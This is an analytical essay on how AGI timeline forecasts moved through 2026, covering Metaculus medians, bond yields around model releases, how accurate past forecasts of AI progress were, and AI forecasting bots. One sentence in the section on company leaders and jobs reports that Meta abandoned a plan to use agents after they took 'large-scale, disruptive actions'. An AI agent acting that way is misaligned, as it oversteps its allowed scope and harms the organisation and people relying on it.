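On 20 June 2026, the Metaculus median was 16 months later than it had been in July 2023, so the time left until that date had shortened only because three years had passed. The median then moved almost three years earlier in under six months, which put it about a year and a half earlier than in July 2023.

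The median forecast for weakly general AI, the easier of the two targets, is later than it was in 2023. In 2023, The Decoder reported a median of January 2026. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus showed a median of 3 September 2027.

### Before and after the main releases

About two-thirds of the 2022–23 fall in the forecast AGI date came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, although ChatGPT often gets the credit for early AGI dates. The date moved a further seven years or so earlier over the next four months. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) put the wait at about ten years on 24 March 2023, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4. We have no reading between the two launches, so we cannot tell how much each contributed.

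The Decoder wrote that recent advances, especially in language models, probably caused the drop in the medians. That is plausible for most of the drop but not for its start. A comment under *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* pointed out that the medians had moved later throughout 2021 and then begun moving earlier around December. The commenter could name several impressive models from after February 2022, including PaLM and Gato, but remembered nothing pivotal from December.

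The reasoning models of late 2024 fit the timing better. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December, three months after it released the first such model, o1-preview. The Metaculus median was 1 January 2032 on 22 December and 4 April 2030 two months later. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* also links the short timelines of early 2025 to these models. However, Google, xAI and the Chinese lab DeepSeek all released models between the two readings, so o3 may not explain the whole shift.

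By 13 October 2025, the date on Barnett's question page was October 2033, three and a half years later than in February. OpenAI had released GPT-5 on 7 August, and at least one forecaster lengthened their timeline afterwards. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains that its author had thought it quite plausible that progress in 2025 would be unusually fast, but had not seen this happen.

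In the readings closest to GPT-5's launch, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI barely changed, from 2 May 2027 on 18 July to 16 April 2027 on 5 September. Over the following five weeks, the median date shifted later by four months. Members were either slow to react to GPT-5 or reacting to something else.

Commentators sometimes explain forecast changes that did not happen. In February 2026, JLW Newsletter's *AGI Timelines* (2026) said the Metaculus median had moved from 2032–33 to 2031 and called this "almost certainly a reaction" to that month's model releases. But the copy of the Metaculus page in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* shows a median of April 2033 on 26 February. The newsletter may have used an old figure, since Metaculus had shown a date close to 2031 in December 2024.

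Expectations in the AI world shifted that winter. Wiblin (2026) recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that he recorded a video about why experts' timelines had lengthened, but another big change of mood was under way before he published it. In April, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier. Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview that spring, but the median date among Metaculus members was five months later on 20 June than in mid-March.

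The Metaculus forecast then moved 27 months earlier between June and 26 October. In that period OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and welcomed reporters to the "AGI era", and AI solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. The mathematical results changed some minds. *hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes how its author predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, decided in the summer that this forecast had failed, and then found the case more ambiguous on closer inspection. Nobody has published a comparable account of why Metaculus members changed their forecasts, and four months between readings is too long to separate the effect of Astra from that of the mathematical results.

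METR's report on Anthropic came out on 5 November, and the median moved another seven months earlier between 26 October and 6 December. Metaculus lists the AI Futures Project's update, which relied on that report, among the factors that bring the date closer, so some members thought it relevant. But the median also moved seven months earlier over 17 days in February and March 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's later copy of the page, and five months of that change had reversed by June. In October 2025 it moved four months in 17 days with no flagship release from the four leading labs. A seven-month change is therefore not much larger than the usual fluctuation, though the 27-month change before it is much harder to dismiss as fluctuation.

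A systematic count also suggests that new models move forecasts less than the anecdotes imply. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, compared the general AI median 15 trading days before and after 30 release dates for flagship models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. The median moved earlier around 17 of the dates and later around 13. If moves in either direction were equally likely, 17 or more would be earlier about 29% of the time.

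The four labs released models on 16 dates in 2025, or one every 23 days on average. A commentator can therefore find a recent release to explain almost any movement in the forecasts that year.

### What happens to the date without news

Forecasters' median date should move later as time passes without AGI, even if they learn nothing else. The size of this shift can be estimated from the February 2025 forecast, in which members gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 10 October 2026, 50% by 4 April 2030 and 75% by 18 April 2038.

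Once October 2026 has passed without AGI, the first 25% has gone. Half of the remaining 75% is 37.5%, so the new median is the date at which the old curve reached 25 + 37.5, or 62.5%. In general, the new median is where the old curve reached

(100% + chance already used up) ÷ 2

The next table applies this to the February 2025 forecast, with the chance spread evenly between the quartiles.

| Date reached without AGI | Chance used up | Median with no other news | Median on Metaculus |
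|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | 0% | April 2030 | April 2030 |
| 13 October 2025 | 10% | November 2031 | October 2033 |
| 10 October 2026 | 25% | April 2034 | November 2030 (26 October) |

Spreading the probability evenly somewhat exaggerates the drift. A smooth curve through the same quartiles would put the two later medians at about early 2031 and early 2033.

Between February and October 2025, members moved the date back by 42 months. It would have moved 11 to 19 months even without bad news. The rest came from members losing confidence in early AGI, or from a change in who was forecasting.

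In the last row, the median for October 2026 is seven months later than the median for February 2025. Without news, it would have been about three or four years later. Members had therefore become considerably more confident that AGI was close, although a chart of the median would seem to show slightly more caution.

The drift is uneven because members don't update their forecasts continuously. A forecast that hasn't been updated still assigns probability to dates that have passed, so the published median stays too early. When the member updates it, the median jumps to a later date, even if the member has learned nothing new.

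On 26 October 2026, the Metaculus forecast gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI had arrived by 23 September. Some members may not have updated their forecasts, or some may have thought that Astra, released on 3 September, had already met the question's conditions. The question can resolve to a past date, so members who believed this would be right to put some probability on one.

### Should the next move be predictable?

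A forecaster who is sure of raising their estimate next month should raise it today. More precisely, for a well-calibrated forecaster:

chance today = average of the possible later chances, weighted by how likely each is

A forecaster might give AGI by 2030 a 40% chance and think there is a 70% chance that the next big model will impress them. If an impressive model would raise their estimate to 46%, a disappointing one has to lower it to 26%, because 0.7 × 46 + 0.3 × 26 = 40. This forecaster will usually raise their estimate, so a run of small increases is compatible with good calibration as long as there is a real chance of a larger drop.

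The rule applies to the chance of AGI by a fixed date, not to the median date, which should drift later for as long as AGI fails to arrive. We should therefore hold the deadline fixed when testing the Metaculus forecasts for predictable movement. We calculated these figures by interpolating linearly between the published quartiles.

| Date read | Chance of general AI before 2032 |
|---|---|
| 22 December 2024 | 50% |
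| 22 February 2025 | 55% |
| 30 October 2025 | 42% |
| 20 June 2026 | 43% |
| 26 October 2026 | 55% |

The chance fell and then recovered, staying within a 13-point range, while the median moved back and forth by three and a half years. The median swings more because the curve is fairly flat around 2030, so a modest change of opinion shifts the 50% date a long way. The five readings show no sign of a forecast that always moves in one direction, but they are too few to prove that members are well calibrated. The October 2025 figure comes from Anthony's question page, which also lists the general AI forecast.

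The shift toward earlier dates in 2022–23 looks more suspicious. A well-calibrated forecast can move sharply after a single large surprise, such as an unexpected breakthrough. But when a forecast moves the same way month after month, people are probably reacting too little to each piece of news. They may start out believing that AGI is far off and give up that belief only gradually, so each new model moves them a little when the first few should have moved them a lot.

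Changes in who was forecasting could also produce such a trend. The number of people forecasting weakly general AI grew from about 20 in early 2020 to 747 by the time The Decoder wrote about it. If the newcomers expected AGI sooner than the early members did, the median date would have moved steadily earlier even if no one under-reacted.

The trend would still have been hard to exploit. A commenter on Leong's post fitted a straight line through the falling medians and found that the forecast date was moving 5.5 years earlier each calendar year. If that had continued, members would have expected AGI immediately by October 2025. Their general AI median that month was instead eight years away. Anyone who had extrapolated the rise during 2021 would also have been wrong within a year.

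The same caution applies to the specialists who in 2026 moved their forecasts to earlier dates. The AI Futures Project did so in April, August and November, and Sentinel followed later in November. Another move towards earlier dates by the project is not a safe prediction. Its three revisions in the same direction might suggest that it reacted too slowly to the first evidence, but its previous big change, at the end of 2025, was towards later dates.

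### The case for watching interest rates

Investors in government bonds have trillions of dollars at stake, unlike Metaculus members, who can win only points. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if these investors expected AGI soon.

The argument works whether AGI turns out well or badly. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save today, and people who expect to be dead have none. In both cases borrowers have to offer a higher rate to persuade anyone to lend. A simple version of the standard formula, which leaves out uncertainty about growth, is

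real rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance that savings stop mattering

Here γ measures how fast an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With γ at 2, raising expected growth from 2% to 5% a year adds six percentage points to the real interest rate. A 1% yearly chance of extinction adds about one percentage point.

When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, real interest rates for 30 to 50 years ahead were low. They suggested that either investors thought transformative AI unlikely within that time, or the market was badly underestimating its likelihood. An investor who believed the second could bet on it by selling long-term bonds.

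Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of economic growth on interest rates depends on the kind of growth. If growth only meant more of what we already buy, rich people would soon have little use for extra money. But if AI creates new products, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, people may want to save for them. Low rates would then be compatible with expecting AGI soon.

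### What bond yields did when new models came out

Many things besides AI affect the level of interest rates, so Andrews and Farboodi instead measured how bond yields changed around the release of new AI models. They assumed that investors learn something from a release about how fast AI is advancing. A bond's yield is the return a buyer gets by holding it until it matures, and it falls when the bond's price rises.

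The first version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covered the model releases of 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell around those dates and stayed lower for weeks, according to the abstract. The July 2026 version extends the study to the 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025, with the same result. On average, yields on US Treasury bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and were still down about six weeks later. Yields on inflation-protected Treasuries also fell.

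To separate the effect of model releases from everything else that moves bond yields, the two economists fitted a regression to daily yield changes. It estimated a separate effect for each day from 30 trading days before a release to 30 after, so that a change could be divided between releases whose windows overlapped. They then repeated this 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. With a shorter window of 15 trading days on either side, few of the random sets produced as large a fall in yields as the real release dates did at maturities of five years or more. Much of the fall came in the two or three weeks before a release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

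They also split the releases by whether the Metaculus median moved earlier. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where it did, while the changes around the other 13 were small and statistically insignificant. When they ranked all 30 releases by both measures, bigger moves toward an earlier Metaculus date tended to come with bigger falls in yields, with a correlation of about 0.6 for ten-year inflation-protected bonds. This is some of the best evidence that the site's short-term movements are more than noise. The evidence is weaker over the longer window, where the correlation drops to about 0.2 and could easily be due to chance.

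The overall result holds when any single release is removed, but it is no longer statistically significant without some pairs or trios of releases. The falls around the 17 releases hold up for long maturities when the economists control for other economic news. The pooled result over the longer window loses statistical significance when they correct for having tested many kinds of bond.

### Why did yields fall?

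The direction of the change is puzzling, because yields should have risen if good news about AI means faster growth or a higher risk of extinction.

Taking the simple formula literally, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered either expected growth in consumption by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, these add up to 1.5 and 2.9 points. It is hard to believe that investors lowered their growth expectations that much because of three years of better chatbots, and the economists themselves call the model's assumptions implausible.

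Other explanations let investors expect more growth while yields fall:

- AI may enrich people who own shares while threatening the wages of people who buy safe bonds. The bond buyers then expect to be poorer and save more.
- The gains may go mainly to the wealthy, who save a larger share of their income. Some of that money ends up in bonds and pushes yields down.
- Faster growth would raise tax revenue and make US government debt safer, so investors would accept a lower return. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, favour this one.

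The last explanation is the easiest to check, because investors can buy insurance against a US default. If new models made the debt safer, that insurance should have become cheaper around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in its price. The first two explanations are harder to test with bond data, and nobody has ruled either out yet.

A follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only the developer can run, but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. A general expectation of faster AI progress would not by itself produce opposite reactions. One possible reason for the difference is that open models spread the gains more widely, which would fit the explanations based on inequality.

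None of the explanations obviously accounts for the 13 releases where the Metaculus date moved later. If good news lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but yields did not rise around these releases. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the releases were not bad news. Members' answers to another Metaculus question, on whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 releases and 1.3 around the other 17. Nearly all of that movement came in 2022 and 2023, because the answer has been above 95% since late 2023. In February 2025, members forecasting general AI still put a 25% chance on it arriving after April 2038.

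## How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

It is too early to score a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2032. The few AGI questions that have settled had very early deadlines, such as whether OpenAI would announce AGI in 2025. Traders gave that about a 25% chance, and it did not happen, which is the result to expect three times in four if the forecast was sound. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of settled forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses.

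Loosely worded predictions are hard to score even after the predicted date arrives. The journalist Kevin Roose predicted that at least one company would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. Whether Greg Brockman's "I think we're there" fulfilled that prediction depends on what counts as a claim.

Most of the usable evidence therefore comes from forecasts of nearer milestones, such as benchmark scores, company revenue and mathematical results. Even questions about these can take years to resolve. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. By June 2023 only 69 had resolved unambiguously, according to Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023).

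### Brier scores and calibration

The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose Mia and Leo forecast ten events, and three of them happen. Mia gives each event a 30% chance. Leo gives a 60% chance to each of five events, including the three that happen, and 0% to the rest.

- Mia's score: (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) ÷ 10 = 0.21
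- Leo's score: (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6² + 5 × 0²) ÷ 10 = 0.12

Mia and Leo are both well calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as their forecasts imply. Three in ten of the events Mia gave a 30% chance happened, as did three in five of the events Leo gave a 60% chance. Leo has the better score because he could tell which events were more likely.

Calibration is measured over many forecasts, so one surprising outcome cannot show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated. Someone who gives 2% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.96 on that question, close to the worst possible score of 1, but this will happen to a calibrated forecaster on average once in every fifty such forecasts.

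### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about threats to humanity, including AI. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had been resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the forecasts with the outcomes. The table shows the probability each group had given to what AI later achieved.

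| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes were not independent, because faster progress in language models made all of them more likely. If they had been, the superforecasters' figures would have given all four about a one in 32,000 chance of happening, and the experts' figures one in 500. Even if the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four could be no higher than the lowest figure in each column, which is about one in 43 for superforecasters and one in 12 for experts. The experts may have been unlucky, but bad luck is a less plausible explanation for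 the superforecasters' errors.

General caution about technology does not explain the miss, because the same superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about two climate technologies. The superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to be capturing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually were.

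Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and a sample of the educated public did much worse. But individual superforecasters and experts were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly.

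The tournament's AGI questions are still open. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while domain experts gave 9%. Only five domain experts answered, so even a clear result in 2030 will be weak evidence of how accurately experts in general forecast AGI.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

LEAP's panel began forecasting in the summer of 2025, and AI has already passed several of its forecasts.

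| Measure | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Medians for the end of 2026: public 3 hours, experts 3.4, superforecasters 3.5 | 3.1 hours, reported on 8 May 2026 |
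| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Several of the figures here come from Benjamin Todd's October review of these forecasts. Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel, so the typical forecast was further off than his.

Todd puts the best LiveCodeBench Pro score at 53% by the end of 2025, while the Forecasting Research Institute reported 33% for GPT-5.2. The benchmark's questions change over time, which may explain the difference. By either score, AI reached the experts' forecast for 2030 about five years early.

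Todd also writes that in April AI reached the three-hour time horizon that most people had expected by the end of 2026. METR published that result in May, and it exceeded only the public's median forecast. The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts could still prove too high, though that looks unlikely. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the Forecasting Research Institute's figures imply that nearly nine-tenths of the growth experts expected by December, measured in doublings, had appeared within three weeks.

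Not all forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI scored the forecasts that 421 people made in an online survey about AI progress during 2025. Most respondents were fairly new to the field, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
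| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

This group expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Todd, forecasting in the second half of that year, expected only 32% by the end of 2026. The rise in scores was therefore possible to foresee, and people who followed AI closely as a hobby or early in their careers did better on this benchmark than a more senior panel.

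Revenue grew faster than even these forecasters expected. It also grew faster than in the *AI 2027* scenario, which overestimated the pace of progress on most other measures. The scenario had the largest AI company bringing in revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was bringing in about $65 billion. Todd may have overcorrected with his median forecast of $225 billion for all the leading companies by the end of 2026.

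### The famous mathematics problems

The largest recorded miss was on when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In December 2024, AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. In November, an Anthropic mathematician posted a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, found while working with Claude, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

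A median of 2054 can't be given a Brier score because it doesn't show how likely the researchers thought an answer by 2026 was. LEAP's version of the question produced probabilities that can be scored. In August and September 2025, LEAP experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to, by 2027. Their probability rose to 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. If either result counts as a yes, the 10% forecast scores 0.81 and Todd's 7% by December 2027 scores 0.86.

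Todd had expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as on FrontierMath, and having original ideas. Many people probably did too. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

### Company leaders, jobs and growth

Todd ranks superforecasters and the general public as having underestimated AI progress the most, with AI experts somewhat better but still too slow. Of the groups he compares, only company leaders mostly expected progress too early, usually by no more than a year. This ranking is less rigorous than the others in this section because company leaders seldom give probabilities, which a Brier score requires. Superforecasters may also have shifted toward expecting faster progress since 2022, as their forecasts for the time horizon were slightly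 higher than the experts' by spring 2026.

Predictions that AI would replace workers have been less accurate than predictions about what models can do. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. In August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger listed a report that Meta had abandoned a plan to cut some teams by 60% and use agents instead, after agents took "large-scale, disruptive actions". It also listed the 2016 claim by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that hospitals should stop training radiologists. AI has changed radiologists' work, but hospitals still employ them.

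Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or total employment by now, and they were right. But a Stanford study found that entry-level employment had fallen 19% in the fields AI affects most. A fall like that can be serious for new graduates and still barely show in national figures.

### Does early progress on tests mean early AGI?

If forecasters were too slow on benchmarks, it is tempting to conclude that their AGI dates are too late as well. How far this follows depends on how differently the two camps expected the benchmarks to go:

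new odds of early AGI = old odds × (chance of the result if AGI is near ÷ chance of it if AGI is far)

A reader who gives AGI by 2032 a 40% chance should raise that estimate to 57% after seeing rapid benchmark gains, if such gains were 80% likely with AGI near and 40% likely with AGI far away. If the gains were 70% likely even with AGI far away, the estimate should rise only to 43%.

The 2025 survey suggests that the smaller change is closer to the truth. People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others, but Epoch AI found they were no more accurate, so a year of results did not show which group was right. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the settled questions was unrelated to how dangerous they thought the coming century would be.

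There are also good reasons to expect AI to pass tests before it can do people's jobs. Developers can train towards a benchmark, and some AI companies employ people to raise particular scores. Researchers also tend to write tests that current models fail but the next few might pass. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. AI would therefore beat many tests whether AGI was three years away or thirty.

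A job also requires many steps in a row to go right. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time would finish a 20-step project without an error only 12% of the time. At 95% per step, it would succeed 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. Benchmark scores can therefore be high for a while with little effect on employment. Small gains in per-step accuracy could then cause a sudden effect, so a lack of disruption to the labour market in 2026 is weak evidence that there will be none in 2030.

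The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. Revenue is the main evidence against the claim about usefulness. Customers pay for results rather than test scores, and they have paid about twice what even enthusiasts expected. The mathematical proofs don't fit his claim either, because nobody had the answers to train models on.

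People who predicted a late AGI date because they expected slow progress in benchmarks or mathematics have the most reason to change their forecast, since that expectation was wrong. Those who expected AI to do well on tests quickly, but consider tests a poor guide to general ability, have much less reason to change theirs.

### Errors that averaging does not remove

In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. Combining forecasts could not help much when superforecasters and experts were wrong in the same direction. Superforecasters put the chance of Olympiad gold at 2.3% and experts put it at 8.6%. The average, about 5%, was still a bad forecast, because it happened. Extremising, which Metaculus once used to push combined forecasts towards 0% or 100%, would have made this one worse by moving it closer to 0%.

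Todd traces his own early misses to two mistakes that others could easily share. One was to read benchmark scores on the wrong scale. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who expects another two points every six months will predict 12% two years later. If the score keeps doubling, it will be at 64%. (Growth has to slow as it nears 100%, but by then the straight-line forecast is already far behind.)

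His other mistake was to compromise between two trends. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. That was a reasonable hedge for one person. But when hundreds of people hedge the same way, their average also falls halfway, and the size of the group makes it look more certain than it is.

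### AI systems that forecast

AI systems now make forecasts themselves. A typical system uses one or more language models to break a question into parts, search for news, produce several forecasts and combine them.

Metaculus has run a series of contests between such bots and its Pro Forecasters, people with excellent records on the site. For a yes-or-no question where the answer is yes, the bot team's score is

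100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

so a negative number means the Pros did better. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20, which means they typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did. By spring 2026 the score was −1.25. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported −0.26 for the latest contest, far too small a gap to show that the Pros were really better. Individual Pros still took the top four places.

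The claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters is more disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had projected this for November 2026, four months later. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had answered only once, in July 2024, and had worked largely alone. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute acknowledges that the human data is old and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

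A bigger problem is that about half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the systems have access to the current price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did worse than the market price they had been given. The benchmark's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. They scored 68.1 with it, but repeating the price would have scored 70.9. Only the superforecasters and a system from Cassi AI came close to showing that they could improve on the price.

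*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research, reached a similar conclusion about language models and found that superforecasters added far more. Earlier claims that models matched superforecasters, including one in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), relied mainly on questions whose answers were already known. Metaculus's review *AI forecasting in 2026* questions the reliability of such tests because an online search can reveal the answer.

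These contests don't show that AI can predict when AGI will arrive, because their questions settle within weeks or months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* asked two systems how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI, with computer checks on data centres. They put the probability at 1% and 2.2%. The blog's author, who supports such a treaty, thought the question was too different from those the systems had proved they could forecast. The same doubt applies to any date they give for AGI.

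### What bots would do to a combined forecast

AI forecasters could improve the small markets on AGI. Few people will spend weeks researching a contract for an expected gain of $170, but one of the AI systems Astral Codex Ten tried answered a long-range question in five minutes for $8. de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that builds these systems, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. AI forecasters could cheaply correct mistakes such as an earlier AGI deadline priced above a later one, but they would add much less if they mostly copied the existing price.

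On a site that gives recent forecasts more weight, as Metaculus does, bots could also gain influence just by updating often. If the site counted bots in its general AI forecast, about 60 that updated after everyone else would have roughly half the weight.

Those 60 would not be independent of one another. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that, in a survey of bot makers from the spring contest, nine of the ten best performers who replied were using the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.4. If ten bots' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by only 9%. Adding weaker bots can lower the score: in the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12 against the Pros, compared with −0.26 for a team of the best ten.

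Shared instructions can also lead bots to make the same error. Metaculus tells all its own bots in their prompt that good forecasters lean towards the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is sound advice for most questions about elections or oil prices, but on AI progress it could lead a bot to repeat the superforecasters' mistake of 2022.
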